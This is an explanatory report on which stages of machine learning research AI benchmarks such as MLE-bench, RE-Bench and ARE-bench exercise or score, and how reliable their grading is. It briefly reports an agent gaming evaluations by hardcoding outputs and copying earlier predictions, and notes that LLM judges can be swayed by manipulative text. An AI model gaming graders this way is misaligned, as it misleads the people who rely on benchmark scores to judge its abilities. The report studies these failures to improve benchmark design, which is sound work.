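# Which stages of machine learning research do AI research benchmarks test?

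## The stages of machine learning research and the benchmarks built around them

Machine learning research is the study of how to build computer systems that learn from data and why those systems behave as they do. Most of it is experimental. Researchers train models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to data, and measure what the models can do. AI companies and academic groups have built benchmarks that test AI systems on parts of this research. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) defines a benchmark as a reusable set of problems with a straightforward procedure for scoring the answers. For example, MLE-bench consists of 75 data science competitions from the website Kaggle, and PaperBench consists of 20 conference papers that the AI system has to replicate.

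Many people read scores on AI research benchmarks as evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. In his report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Owen explains that if AI could meaningfully speed up its own development, the pace of change might become rapid, and society would want some warning. Leading AI companies have discussed adding such abilities to the policies that govern how they develop models. But a score supports conclusions only about the parts of research that the benchmark's tasks cover. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3.8-Max, a Chinese language model whose developers report a score of 93.0% on PaperBench Code-Dev. This variant of PaperBench grades the code written to replicate a paper, but does not run it or check whether it reproduces the paper's results. Interpreting such a score therefore requires a list of what research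 consists of.

### The nine stages of a project

A machine learning project involves nine kinds of work: problem selection, problem framing, literature review, ideation, experiment design, implementation, running experiments, analysis and reporting. The following example, an invented but ordinary project, shows what each one produces.

Problem selection is the decision about which question is worth working on, made before considering any method. For example, a researcher who works on language models could choose among problems such as their arithmetic mistakes, the poor parts of their training data, and the cost of using them on long documents. She decides to work on the cost of long documents. This stage produces only a topic and a reason for preferring it.

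A topic is still too vague to test, so she turns it into a claim. Much of the computation goes into attention, the operation by which a model relates each word of a text to the others, and this computation grows roughly with the square of the text's length. Her claim is that a model that attends to only a quarter of the words can answer questions about long documents almost as accurately as a model that attends to all of them, say within one percentage point. This stage, called problem framing, produces a testable claim with a chosen setting, a comparison and a measure of success.

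In the literature review, she finds out what others have tried, which methods hers must beat, and whether someone has already answered her question. During ideation, she proposes training a small extra network together with the model to pick the words to keep. In experiment design, she decides which runs would show whether this works. She plans to compare her method with full attention and with a control that keeps a random quarter of the words, and to train every version several times because results vary by chance between training runs.

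Implementation produces working code and prepared data, usually after a lot of debugging. To run the experiments, researchers get time on GPUs (the chips used to train models), launch the jobs, monitor them and restart any that crash. This stage produces logs, trained models and raw scores. During analysis, researchers use the scores to draw a conclusion about the claim. In the reporting stage, they present that conclusion in a paper with tables, figures and a statement of limits.

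If the analysis shows that the random control does as well as her method, there may be a bug, and she has to go back to the code. If the method itself is useless, she has to go back to ideation. It may also be that the test questions can be answered from almost any part of a document, in which case her measure of success was wrong and she has to frame the problem again. She might also conclude that the cost of long documents matters less than she thought, and drop the topic.

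Real projects loop in the same way. The eight researchers and engineers Owen interviewed described moving back and forth between tasks, and a bug could start a small cycle of hypotheses and experiments inside the larger one. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) add in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI tools for research, that criticism from peer reviewers can send authors back to the laboratory stage. Lin and colleagues built their benchmark from records of researchers working with AI systems on their own projects. Those researchers went back to the literature after experiments or added experiments while writing the paper.

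Selection and framing are easy to confuse because one person often does both in an afternoon. One of Owen's interviewees separates them, first working out what the important problem is and only then what to do about it, which "looks like a slightly different thing".

### The parts of an agent benchmark

Most of these benchmarks test agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a code editor and a terminal. It issues a command, reads the output and issues the next command until it finishes or runs out of time. The software that gives the model tools, memory and a working procedure is called the scaffold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also calls it the "agent harness" and distinguishes it from the evaluation harness, the infrastructure that assigns tasks, records the agent's steps and adds up the grades.

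A benchmark score reflects both the model and the scaffold it runs in. Anthropic reports that scaffold design substantially affects long coding jobs. In the main ARE-bench experiment, GPT-6.1-Sol ran in Codex and the other six models ran in Claude Code, and Lin and colleagues warn that the differences between models partly reflect the scaffolds.

One of the 75 ARE-bench tasks shows what else a benchmark contains. A researcher was reproducing a published method that matches photographs to a three-dimensional scene in order to work out where the camera stood. Training had begun, but part of the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) was stuck at zero, and each step took about 28 seconds. The researcher asked for a repair, and Lin and colleagues turned the request into a test with these parts:

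- The task description summarises the project's earlier decisions, requires the agent to get training going again while keeping to the method in the paper, and lists what it must hand in.
- The starting files are 18 files of unfinished project code and four supporting files, among them the paper and the log of the faulty run. The full dataset and the pretrained models that the method needs are already installed.
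- The budget is one GPU, eight processors, 64 GiB of memory and four hours.
- The grader works through a checklist of 20 items, each of which passes or fails. The agent never sees the checklist.

Two attempts at this task got training to run again. One passed all 20 items. The other passed 16 because it had changed how the method computes its loss and decides which image regions match. A grader that checked only whether the loss was falling could have given both attempts the same mark.

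A benchmark's time budget restricts which parts of research can occur. An agent with four hours, for example, cannot spend a month on a line of work and then give it up. Time limits in ARE-bench run from 30 minutes to 48 hours. Kong and colleagues note that many benchmarks last minutes or hours, while real research takes weeks or months of delayed feedback and failed attempts.

When a task has a numerical goal, a program can compute the score, such as a trained model's accuracy on data the agent never saw. This checks what the agent did, not what it claims to have done. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. No simple program can decide whether a conclusion follows from an experiment, so many benchmarks grade open-ended work with an LLM judge, a language model that scores the output, usually against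 a rubric or checklist.

LLM judges are cheap but have known faults. Kong and colleagues report that these judges tend to favour positive verdicts, long answers and their own output, defer to apparent authority, and are vulnerable to text written to manipulate them. Human graders are also inconsistent. In one study cited in their survey, different human reviewers' scores correlated at only about 0.41, and an automated reviewer's scores correlated with human scores at 0.42.

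Lin and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters by having two further language models grade the same work. The two agreed on 92.8% of 9,874 pass-or-fail verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.717. In 648 of the 715 disagreements, the DeepSeek judge failed an item that the Qwen judge passed. The ranking of the tested models barely changed, so comparisons within the benchmark look fairly reliable. The absolute scores look less reliable, since Qwen passed 88% of the items and DeepSeek 82%. Two judges can also agree and both be wrong, and Lin and colleagues name independent human grading as the next step.

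Some benchmarks also have a human baseline, which is the result people achieve on the same tasks, ideally with the same tools and amount of time. Without a baseline, it is hard to judge how good a score is. An agent that scores 40% has done poorly if experts score 90%, but rather well if they score 45%. Baselines are expensive because they take days of skilled people's time.

### Two published stage schemes

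Two papers from 2026 divide the research process into different stages. Kong and colleagues use eight: idea generation, literature review, coding and experiments, making tables and figures, paper writing, peer review, rebuttal and revision, and dissemination through posters, talks and the like. The first four produce the contribution itself. Lin and colleagues use seven: survey, design, data and environment, code, execution, analysis, and writing. Neither paper uses the nine stages described above, so the placements in this table are a matter of interpretation.

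| Stage | Kong and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | No stage of its own; nearest is idea generation | No stage of its own; nearest is survey |
| Problem framing | Idea generation | Survey |
| Literature review | Literature review | Survey |
| Ideation | Idea generation | Survey (hypotheses) and code (new methods) |
| Experiment design | Split between idea generation and coding and experiments | Design |
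| Implementation | Coding and experiments | Data and environment; code |
| Running experiments | Coding and experiments | Execution |
| Analysis | Coding and experiments | Mostly analysis |
| Reporting | Tables and figures; paper writing | Mostly writing |

The schemes divide different parts of a research project in detail. Kong and colleagues have one stage for everything between the idea and the figures, and three for what happens after the paper is written. Lin and colleagues divide the middle of the project finely and end with the paper, its submission and the reply to reviewers. Both schemes divide the start of a project only coarsely.

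Kong and colleagues call idea generation the "entry point" of research and include hypotheses, research questions and experimental directions in it. The category covers tests that give the agent a problem and require it to propose a method, but it would also cover tests that require the agent to decide which problem deserves a year of work. A reader who sees benchmarks listed under idea generation therefore cannot tell whether any of them tests the choice of problem.

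ARE-bench includes problem definition as one of the two halves of its survey stage. Its tasks cover ten kinds of problem-definition request, including generating candidate research questions and assessing their novelty and feasibility, but none requires deciding which question is most worth the effort. Survey-stage tasks also typically start with reading notes and a candidate research question already in the folder, which suggests that the benchmark doesn't test this choice. Because the other half is literature review, an agent could do well on the survey stage largely by finding papers and checking references.

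Both schemes suit their purposes. Kong and colleagues were sorting existing tools and tests, and Lin and colleagues were sorting what researchers ask agents to do. If researchers rarely ask an agent to choose a problem for them, a scheme based on their requests will barely cover that choice. But a scheme that leaves out a stage cannot show that the stage lacks tests, so this report keeps selection, framing and ideation separate.

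### What researchers expected in 2024

Owen's interviews, published in August 2024 with funding from the UK AI Safety Institute, are an early record of how researchers connected benchmarks to automation. He spoke for an hour with each of eight people, four of whom had helped to develop large language models. They disagreed widely about how fast automation would come, but all eight expected it to centre on implementation work, such as coding and debugging, over the next five years and to reach the creation of hypotheses and the analysis of results later. They named open-ended planning, deep reasoning and novelty among the obstacles to automating those harder tasks.

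Owen also showed them two tasks from tests then in development. In one, an agent had to replace the attention in an existing model with sparse attention, the family of methods that the invented project above belongs to, then retrain the model and measure it. In the other, it had to find a timing bug in GPU code. Five of the eight thought that an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments like the sparse attention task would speed up AI research significantly, and six thought the same of an agent able to do the debugging. One, who had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, estimated that an agent able to do such experiments would take over 60% of working time. Another thought that it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

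These estimates are guesses by a small group, and Owen calls them approximate and speculative. They also predate the agents of 2026, but their broad ordering has lasted. Kong and colleagues, who cover work up to June 2026, still find AI strongest on structured tasks with checkable results and weakest on new ideas and scientific judgment.

The interviews suggest that the hours a stage of research takes can understate its importance. Six of the eight interviewees stressed that planning and forming hypotheses matter enormously, although they take up little dedicated time. One said that finding the topic is "such high leverage", because a project on an unimportant question stays unimportant however well the rest goes. An agent could therefore take over most of a researcher's hours without making the most consequential decision, what to study. Neither of Owen's two example tasks tested that decision.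 For high-level planning, which includes choosing a research direction, the interviewees suggested a test in which the agent improves a large project in whatever way it likes, but the task still specified what to improve, such as performance.

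## When a benchmark exercises a stage

A benchmark can include a stage of research without testing it. Suppose an agent only had to write the training code for the invented project on long documents. Its instructions would include the researcher's topic, claim and experimental plan, so its score wouldn't show whether it could have come up with any of them.

Published comparison tables often don't show whether an agent was free to do a stage, had to do it, or was graded on it. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026), for example, uses a tick or a cross to show whether each of 14 benchmarks involves a given stage, and a tick could mean any of the three.

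### Four treatments and the tests that separate them

The designers of a benchmark can treat a stage in four ways. The labels below are not standard terms in the literature.

- **Supplied:** the designers hand over the stage's output, such as a dataset and a metric.
- **Open:** the agent may do the stage but can succeed without it.
- **Required:** the agent cannot succeed without doing the stage.
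- **Scored:** the quality of the stage gets a mark of its own.

A stage is supplied rather than open if the agent may not use its own version of the stage's output. In Cui's test environment, for example, an agent designs a study and then receives a written result from the software. The agent cannot run the study itself, so running experiments is supplied. A stage also counts as open if the designers neither provide its output nor ask for it, so calling a stage open is a weak claim.

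A stage is open rather than required if an agent could skip it and still get full marks. One such agent, even a hypothetical one, is enough to show that the stage is open.

A benchmark scores a stage, rather than only requiring it, if a change in the quality of that stage alone would change any mark. A better idea often leads to a more accurate model and so to a higher score, but this does not show that the benchmark scores ideas, because the final result has changed too. If two agents submit equally accurate models, one after a careful series of comparisons and the other after a lucky guess, and they get the same marks, the benchmark does not score experiment design. Every scored stage is also required, because an agent that skips it loses marks.

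Programmers have a similar problem with software tests. They often measure code coverage, the share of a program that runs during testing, but code can run without any test checking what it does. To find such code, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, emptied one method (a named block of code) at a time and reran the tests. They called a method pseudo-tested if the tests ran it but all still passed without its contents, and required if at least one test checked one of its effects.

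Vera-Pérez and colleagues give the example of a program that stores a list and counts how often the list has changed. Its only test adds an item and checks the length of the list. The counting code runs during this test, but the test would still pass if a programmer deleted that code. They call methods like this pseudo-tested, and they found some in all 21 Java projects they examined. A research benchmark can be checked the same way, by asking whether an agent could skip a stage without lowering its score.

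Leaving code unchecked is not always a fault. Developers who reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the researchers thought only 30 were worth more testing. Similarly, a benchmark for engineering skill may not need to grade a written report.

### One task through all nine stages

An invented task shows how the tests work. The designers give an agent a small image classifier that sorts photographs of birds into ten species, and 50,000 labelled photographs to train it on. The classifier correctly identifies the species in 85% of a hidden set of test photographs. The agent has one hour on one GPU to improve it and gets full marks if accuracy reaches 90%. In this example, well-known training tricks are enough to get there.

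Problem selection and problem framing are supplied, because the designers have chosen the goal, the data and the measure of success. Literature review and ideation are open, because the agent can rely on tricks it already knows. Experiment design and analysis are also open, because the agent can apply all the tricks at once and train a single time, without comparing anything or interpreting a difference. Implementation and running experiments are required, because the agent has to change the code and train a model. Reporting is open because nobody reads an explanation. No stage is scored, because the only mark is for accuracy, and several stages contribute to it.

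Now suppose the designers withhold the metric and say only that volunteers will use the classifier to find rare birds. The hidden metric averages the accuracy for each of the ten species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. An agent that tries to classify the most photographs correctly overall may do badly on the rare species and lose marks, so problem framing is now required. If the hidden metric were still plain accuracy, an agent could get full marks without thinking about what to optimize, and framing would be open but not required.

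If the designers withhold the dataset instead, the agent must find and label its own photographs of the ten species. The task becomes much harder, but none of the nine labels changes, because implementation includes preparing data and was already required.

In another version, the agent also has to write a report. A judge gives half the marks for clear writing and for correctly identifying which change raised the accuracy, so reporting and analysis are scored. Experiment design is required, because the agent has to train the classifier with and without each change to find out which one helped. If the judge checked only that a report existed, reporting would be required but not scored.

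Finally, the designers could give the agent only a research area, such as small image classifiers, and ask for a report on an experiment. The judge marks the writing and whether the conclusions follow from the results. The task now requires selection and framing, because the agent cannot run an experiment without a question. But the judge does not score selection, so an agent could ask whether ten minutes of training works better than five, answer correctly and get full marks. To score selection, the judge would also have to mark whether the question was worth asking.

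| Stage | Original task | No metric | No dataset | Report added | Research area only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Required |
| Problem framing | Supplied | Required | Supplied | Supplied | Required |
| Literature review | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Ideation | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Experiment design | Open | Open | Open | Required | Required |
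| Implementation | Required, data supplied | Required, data supplied | Required, including data | Required, data supplied | Required, including data |
| Running experiments | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Analysis | Open | Open | Open | Scored | Scored |
| Reporting | Open | Open | Open | Scored | Scored |

Even a benchmark that gives the agent only a research area does not necessarily test ideation, because the agent could compare two existing methods without inventing one. It also does not necessarily test literature review, unless the judge deducts marks for repeating published work.

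### High scores from tuning

The invented task included the assumption that known tricks were enough. For a real benchmark, somebody has to test how far an agent can get by adjusting what it was given. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to such a test. Its testbed, AGENT4SCI, consists of 20 scientific machine learning benchmarks. For each one, an agent gets the paper, code, data, metric and best available model, and has 12 hours on eight GPUs to improve the model.

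In additional tests on six of the benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 could search for better hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each training step, but could not change the model's structure or the loss. The table compares these restricted results with the average of four unrestricted runs. The last column shows whether the original researchers had already tuned the model.

| Benchmark | Improvement, unrestricted | Improvement, tuning only | Already tuned? |
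|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT | 0.5% | 0.2% | Yes |
| DART-Eval | 6.1% | 2.7% | No |
| TIDMAD | 7.5% | 3.5% | No |
| CheMixHub | 11.6% | 1.4% | Yes |
| Mars-Bench | 45.9% | 4.3% | Yes |
| PFDelta | 47.9% | 4.6% | Yes |

Tuning alone produced nearly half of the improvement on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, but only about a tenth on CheMixHub, Mars-Bench and PFDelta. The gains on ATAT are too small relative to the variation between runs to support a conclusion. DART-Eval and TIDMAD are the two benchmarks whose original researchers had not tuned the model, which probably left more to gain from tuning. Six benchmarks are too few to be sure of this explanation.

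The experiment does not show that the other benchmarks require ideation. On Mars-Bench, the agent replaced one well-known object detector with another, which is a change of method but hardly a new idea. On PFDelta, a benchmark about electrical power grids, the agent thought of a non-obvious way to reformulate the training objective in two of the four runs, and those runs improved the result by about 65%. The other two improved it by about 30%. Whether PFDelta requires ideation depends on the threshold for full marks, which AGENT4SCI doesn't set. Ideation is open if full marks mean beating the published model, but it looks required if they mean an improvement of 60%, since no unrestricted run reached that without the reformulation.

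Agents can also skip stages by cheating, so whether a benchmark requires a stage depends partly on how well its designers protect the grader. Before building the final testbed, Zhong and colleagues let an agent work directly on 12 tasks from published repositories. It gamed the evaluation on five of them, using tricks such as hardcoding final outputs and copying predictions from earlier runs. An agent that can get full marks this way doesn't need to train anything. In the final version, a separate agent runs the submitted model on test data that the first agent cannot see, and another checks the record for misconduct. It found none in the main runs.

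### Work that earns no mark

Agents often work through a research stage in their reasoning even though the benchmark doesn't grade it. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) takes five published papers and removes each paper's proposed method from its code, but keeps the data, the evaluation scripts and the older methods that the paper tried to beat. The agent has to propose its own method, but the benchmark scores only its results on the paper's metrics, not any hypotheses it writes down.

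Garikaparthi and colleagues intend their tasks to require both ideation and experiments, but they do not score ideation. Removing the original method prevents the agent from simply running it, but the agent might still score well by tuning an older method. Testing this would require running a restricted agent, as Zhong and colleagues did.

Agents can be poor judges of their own ideas. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Code repeatedly treated a cosine learning-rate schedule, a long-established way of reducing the size of training steps over time, as a creative breakthrough. A grader that measures only accuracy would reward the schedule whenever it helped, even though a judge of originality might have given it no marks.

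Software researchers have measured a similar gap. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) describes a measure called checked coverage, which counts only the code that affects something a test checks. In the experiments the survey covers, an average of 24% of the code that ran did not affect anything a test checked.

### Scores that combine several stages

A final score can depend on several stages. Suppose a project succeeds only if four stages all go well, and an agent has an 80% chance of getting each one right. If the chances are independent, the agent succeeds in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of its projects. Another agent that is perfect at three stages but succeeds at the fourth only 41% of the time would get the same score, although the first agent has room to improve at all four stages and the second at only one.

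One way to locate the weakness is to give the agent completed work for the earlier stages. In *ResearchFlow-Eval*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a seven-stage project from a published paper on predicting movement from brain recordings, and ran it in two ways. In an end-to-end run, the agent builds on its own earlier work, including its mistakes. In a stagewise run, it starts each stage with material that the researchers derived from the published paper's earlier stages.

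When three agents started from the paper's material, their scores for carrying out the experiments rose by 19.5, 31.4 and 18.9 points out of 100. Part of their apparent weakness at experiments therefore came from earlier stages. These figures cover only one paper, with two runs per agent and two LLM judges. A stagewise run also tests less, because the agent is given the earlier stages' work instead of having to do it.

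Researchers can instead read the records of failed runs and decide where each went wrong. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which gives agents a research question but no experimental design, attributes most failures to planning and drawing conclusions. In a simplified list of faults from *EXP-Bench* (2025), the most common was a missing essential part of the implementation, at 39.7%. The tasks differ, so these findings need not conflict. Diagnosing failures at a stage counts as scoring that stage only if the diagnosis affects the marks.

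### How to count coverage

Once every stage has a label, coverage can be stated as a percentage, but that percentage depends heavily on what is counted. The table shows four invented suites (a suite is a benchmark's whole set of tasks) and the share of each task's marks that goes to the report.

| Suite | Number of tasks | Marks for the report |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0% |
| B | 60 | 0% |
| C | 30 | 20% |
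| D | 10 | 50% |

Two of the four suites score reporting, so coverage by suite is 50%. Those two contain 40 of the 200 tasks, so coverage by task is 20%. Coverage by score weight is (30 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.5) / 200, or 5.5%, if every task counts equally, and (0.2 + 0.5) / 4, or 17.5%, if every suite counts equally.

All four percentages are correct. The number of suites shows how many groups of designers thought reporting worth grading, while score weight shows how much a better report could raise an agent's total. The choice of treatment also matters. If suite B required a report but gave no marks for it, 75% of suites and 50% of tasks would require reporting, but the score weights would not change.

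Measurements of what a benchmark tests vary with what is counted. In the main task built by Jiang and colleagues, carrying out the experiments is one of seven stages (14%), but it accounts for 37 of the 99 rubric items (37%), half of the overall score and, in stagewise runs, 48 of the 72 hours (67%). Lin and colleagues divide research work into 33 requirements and 207 narrower ones. ARE-bench covers all 33 but only 150 of the 207, so its coverage is 100% or 72%, depending on which set is used.

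Counting tasks gives large suites a lot of weight. Kong and colleagues list 201 tasks for MLR-Bench and more than 2,400 problems for AstaBench. ResearchGym has five tasks, or 39 if each sub-task counts separately. One of its tasks can take a day, so counting it the same as a short question would badly understate the work involved.

### Coverage, difficulty and grading

The underlying concern is usually called content validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on language model benchmarks, defines this as whether a test's content represents all the important aspects of its subject. Consistent scores are not evidence of content validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still systematically leave out part of its subject.

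Tasks that cover the same stage can differ in difficulty. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) describes a benchmark in which agents receive a paper and its code with some functions missing. They have to write the missing functions, run the experiment and report the result. The task requires implementation whether one function is missing or many, but the agents' performance falls quickly as more are removed. A task can also require an agent to run an experiment but supply the single command needed to do it, in which case it tests almost nothing about the agent's ability to run experiments.

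A benchmark can also exercise a stage but score it inaccurately. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates two conditions for a valid result. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the designers want to measure. Outcome validity means that a passing grade indicates success. The paper assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven.

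One of their examples comes from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline does not allow passengers to change, and the right response is to refuse. But the grader also accepted an empty response. An agent that returned nothing, without looking up any information or knowing the ticket rules, passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on the language model GPT-4o.

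Before releasing a task, Lin and colleagues grade an empty submission and a fabricated one. The empty submission should score close to zero, and the fabricated one should score clearly below real attempts. These checks catch an agent that skips everything, but they are less likely to catch one that skips a single stage. Before calling a stage required, a designer would have to test a submission that lacks only that stage.

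Even a grader that makes no mistakes can check too little. Lin and colleagues graded the same work from three models in two ways. When they checked only the requested deliverables and general standards, each model passed about 69% of the tasks. When they also checked whether the work respected earlier decisions and the project's existing files, the models passed 40.0%, 31.6% and 28.4%. Some of this drop comes simply from adding items, since a model must pass every item to pass a task. But that does not explain why the gap between DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 grew from 0.44 to 11.56 percentage points. The narrower check had missed a difference in how well the two models continued existing work.

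*Silent Success* (2026) cites Inozemtseva and Holmes's study of 31,000 sets of software tests for five Java systems. After controlling for the number of tests in each set, they found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage (how much code the tests ran) and how many faults the tests caught. They concluded that programmers should not use coverage as a quality target.

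## Improving a fixed score: MLAgentBench, MLE-bench and RE-Bench

In MLAgentBench, MLE-bench and RE-Bench, an agent gets a goal, a measure of success and a limited time to reach the best score it can. The bird classifier in the previous section was an invented example of this kind of task.

*ScienceFlow* (2026), which presents an agent system from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, describes such tasks as an optimisation problem. The designers supply a goal, a starting folder of files, a budget B and a final score U. The agent often cannot see U while it works, so it relies on a second measure V, such as its accuracy on examples it has set aside. It saves versions of its work along the way and hands in this one:

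ŝ = the saved version s with the highest V(s), as long as the total cost stays within B

The graders then compute U(ŝ). The agent cannot change the goal or U, even if it notices that U is a poor measure. It can also fail to submit its best version if V is a poor guide to U. For example, when OpenAI gave GPT-4o 100 hours for each MLE-bench competition, the number of medals sometimes fell over time because the scaffold did not always pick the best version.

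### MLAgentBench

*MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) has 13 tasks. Three use standard datasets, such as CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Six are Kaggle competitions, two for beginners and four that opened in 2022 or 2023. Two come from recent research, including BabyLM, in which the agent trains a language model on only 10 million words. In the last two, the agent makes existing code run faster.

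The agent receives a task description, the data without the test answers, an explanation of the metric and usually starter code with a simple working model. It can read and edit files and run Python scripts. Most agents had up to 50 actions and five hours. A single training run takes minutes.

An attempt succeeds if it improves the metric by at least 10% over the starter code. Huang and colleagues ran each agent eight times on each task and recorded how much time and text it used. They did not give the tasks to people, so there is no human baseline.

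The first results are now mainly of historical interest. The best agent used Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, and succeeded in 37.5% of its attempts. It always succeeded at predicting house prices and never at BabyLM.

The 10% rule is much stricter on some tasks than on others. On CIFAR-10, the agent has to improve a working model. The house-price task has no starting model. The reported average improvement among valid submissions is exactly 100% for all seven language models, so success on that task seems to have depended on submitting a valid file.

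On CLRS, a task about predicting the output of classic algorithms, the results table lists a success rate of 42.9% under "baseline" and 25% for the Claude 3 Opus agent. If the baseline figure comes from running the starter code unchanged, luck alone was often enough to pass.

### MLE-bench

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses Kaggle competitions to provide harder tasks and a comparison with people. In these competitions, an organiser publishes a dataset and a metric, and teams try to make the best predictions.

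The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, began with 5,673 completed competitions and removed those run by community members, whose quality Kaggle checks less carefully. They screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75, excluding any whose grading they could not reproduce or whose data they could not sensibly divide into training and test sets. A program can therefore score every task they kept.

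The agent gets the competition's description and data, and in the standard setup it has 24 hours on a machine with one GPU. It submits a CSV file (a plain-text table). For a competition on recognising dog breeds, each row identifies a photograph and gives the probability of each breed. The agent can check its file's format any number of times, but it does not learn its score.

The grader computes the competition's metric and finds where the result would have placed on the private leaderboard, Kaggle's final ranking on hidden data. It then awards medals by Kaggle's rules, which depend on how many teams took part:

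| Medal | 0–99 teams | 100–249 teams | 250–999 teams | 1,000 or more teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | Top 40% | Top 40% | Top 100 | Top 10% |
| Silver | Top 20% | Top 20% | Top 50 | Top 5% |
| Gold | Top 10% | Top 10 | Top 10 plus 0.2% of teams | Top 10 plus 0.2% of teams |

In a competition with 2,000 teams, for example, the top 200 earn at least a bronze medal, the top 100 at least a silver, and the top 14 a gold. The main MLE-bench score is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. A score of 100% would be exceptional for a person, since only nine people had won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions when Chan and colleagues checked.

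This human comparison cost OpenAI very little, but it is rough. Kaggle teams often had weeks or months, and many of them competed before today's methods existed. Kaggle often keeps test data secret after a competition ends. In those cases, OpenAI made a new test set from the public training data, so agents and people were tested on different examples.

In the first results, from October 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview model in the AIDE scaffold did best, earning medals in 16.9% of attempts. GPT-4o earned medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with the OpenHands scaffold and 0.8% with the scaffold from MLAgentBench. AIDE was built for Kaggle competitions and keeps prompting the model to improve its solution until time runs out. Agents in the other two scaffolds sometimes stopped within minutes.

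Chan and colleagues also estimated how often at least one of several attempts would earn a medal. If c out of n runs earned a medal, the chance that a random selection of k runs includes a medal is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose an agent earns a medal in 2 of 16 runs. A single run has a 12.5% chance of a medal, but a random selection of eight of those runs has a 77% chance of including at least one. Averaged over the 75 competitions, o1-preview's score rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. The eight-attempt score overstates what the agent could achieve on its own, because it would not know which of its eight files would earn a medal.

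The models may also have read the winning solutions, since Kaggle publishes many of them. Chan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions to hide which competition each came from, and GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.5% with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. Its familiarity with a competition's web pages also didn't predict its results. But they tested only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and they warn that the reuse of general strategies is hard to detect.

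### MLE-bench scores since 2024

Scores have risen a great deal since then. The table shows some of the results on all 75 competitions, with the month the developers submitted or published them.

| System | Date | Hours per competition | Attempts with a medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE with o1-preview | October 2024 | 24 | 16.9% |
| R&D-Agent with GPT-5 | September 2025 | 12 | 35.1% |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | December 2025 | 24 | 59.6% |
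| Disarray (used leaked test labels) | February 2026 | 24 | 77.8% |
| MLEvolve | February 2026 | 12 | 61.3% |
| ScienceFlow | August 2026 | 24 | 70.2% |
| Pro² Agent | November 2026 | 48 | 76.0% |

Disarray had the highest score on OpenAI's official *MLE-bench* leaderboard in April 2026, but its developers acknowledged that it used leaked answers. OpenAI lists four competitions whose files reveal information about the test answers. In one, the agent must predict whether someone who asked for a free pizza online received it, and the data includes a field for the giver's username. The four competitions make up 5.3% of the benchmark and cannot explain all of Disarray's lead over MLEvolve, although there may be unreported leaks.

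*Pro² Agent* (2026) reports the highest score in the table without declared leakage, but the 76.0% comes from a single run with twice the standard time, and OpenAI recommends at least three runs. The run earned 57 medals, including gold in 19 competitions (25.3%). An earlier system, MARS+, won gold more often (33.8%) but had a lower overall medal rate (62.7%), so which system is better depends on how much a gold medal should count.

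Developers also run their systems on different hardware and for different lengths of time. *Praxist* (2026) therefore compares only systems that its researchers ran on their own machines, and leaves scores from the public leaderboard out of the comparison.

Medals also hide a lot of variation. In experiments on 17 competitions, *MLE-World* (2026) found that 12 never produced a gold medal and nine never produced any medal, so the medal rate could not show progress on them. In a competition about spotting cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams have a perfect score of 1.0, and a submission with 0.99996 earns no medal. *MLE-World* therefore relies mainly on percentiles, which show what share of human teams a submission beats.

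AI companies also use MLE-bench to assess risk. In the system card (safety document) that accompanied GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025, OpenAI lists a 30-task version, MLE-bench-30, as a test of AI self-improvement.

### RE-Bench

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare agents and human experts under more similar conditions. Its researchers built seven environments by hand. In each one, the agent has to do one of the following:

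- make a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing what it produces
- write a faster kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU
- repair a language model after somebody has scrambled its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words
- predict the best settings for a large training run using only small experiments
- build a language model without using division or exponentiation
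- train the language model GPT-2 to answer questions using reinforcement learning
- write a program that gets GPT-3.5 to solve programming problems in the language Rust

Each environment comes with a working but weak starting solution. METR also has a strong reference solution, which it does not show to the agent. Because the environments measure different things, such as running time or prediction error, METR puts the raw results on a common scale:

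normalised score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

The starting solution scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1. Suppose GPT-2 wins 10% of comparisons with another model at the start, and the reference solution wins 60%. An agent that reaches 35% scores (35 − 10) / (60 − 10), or 0.5. An agent that beats the reference solution scores more than 1, so the score has no fixed maximum.

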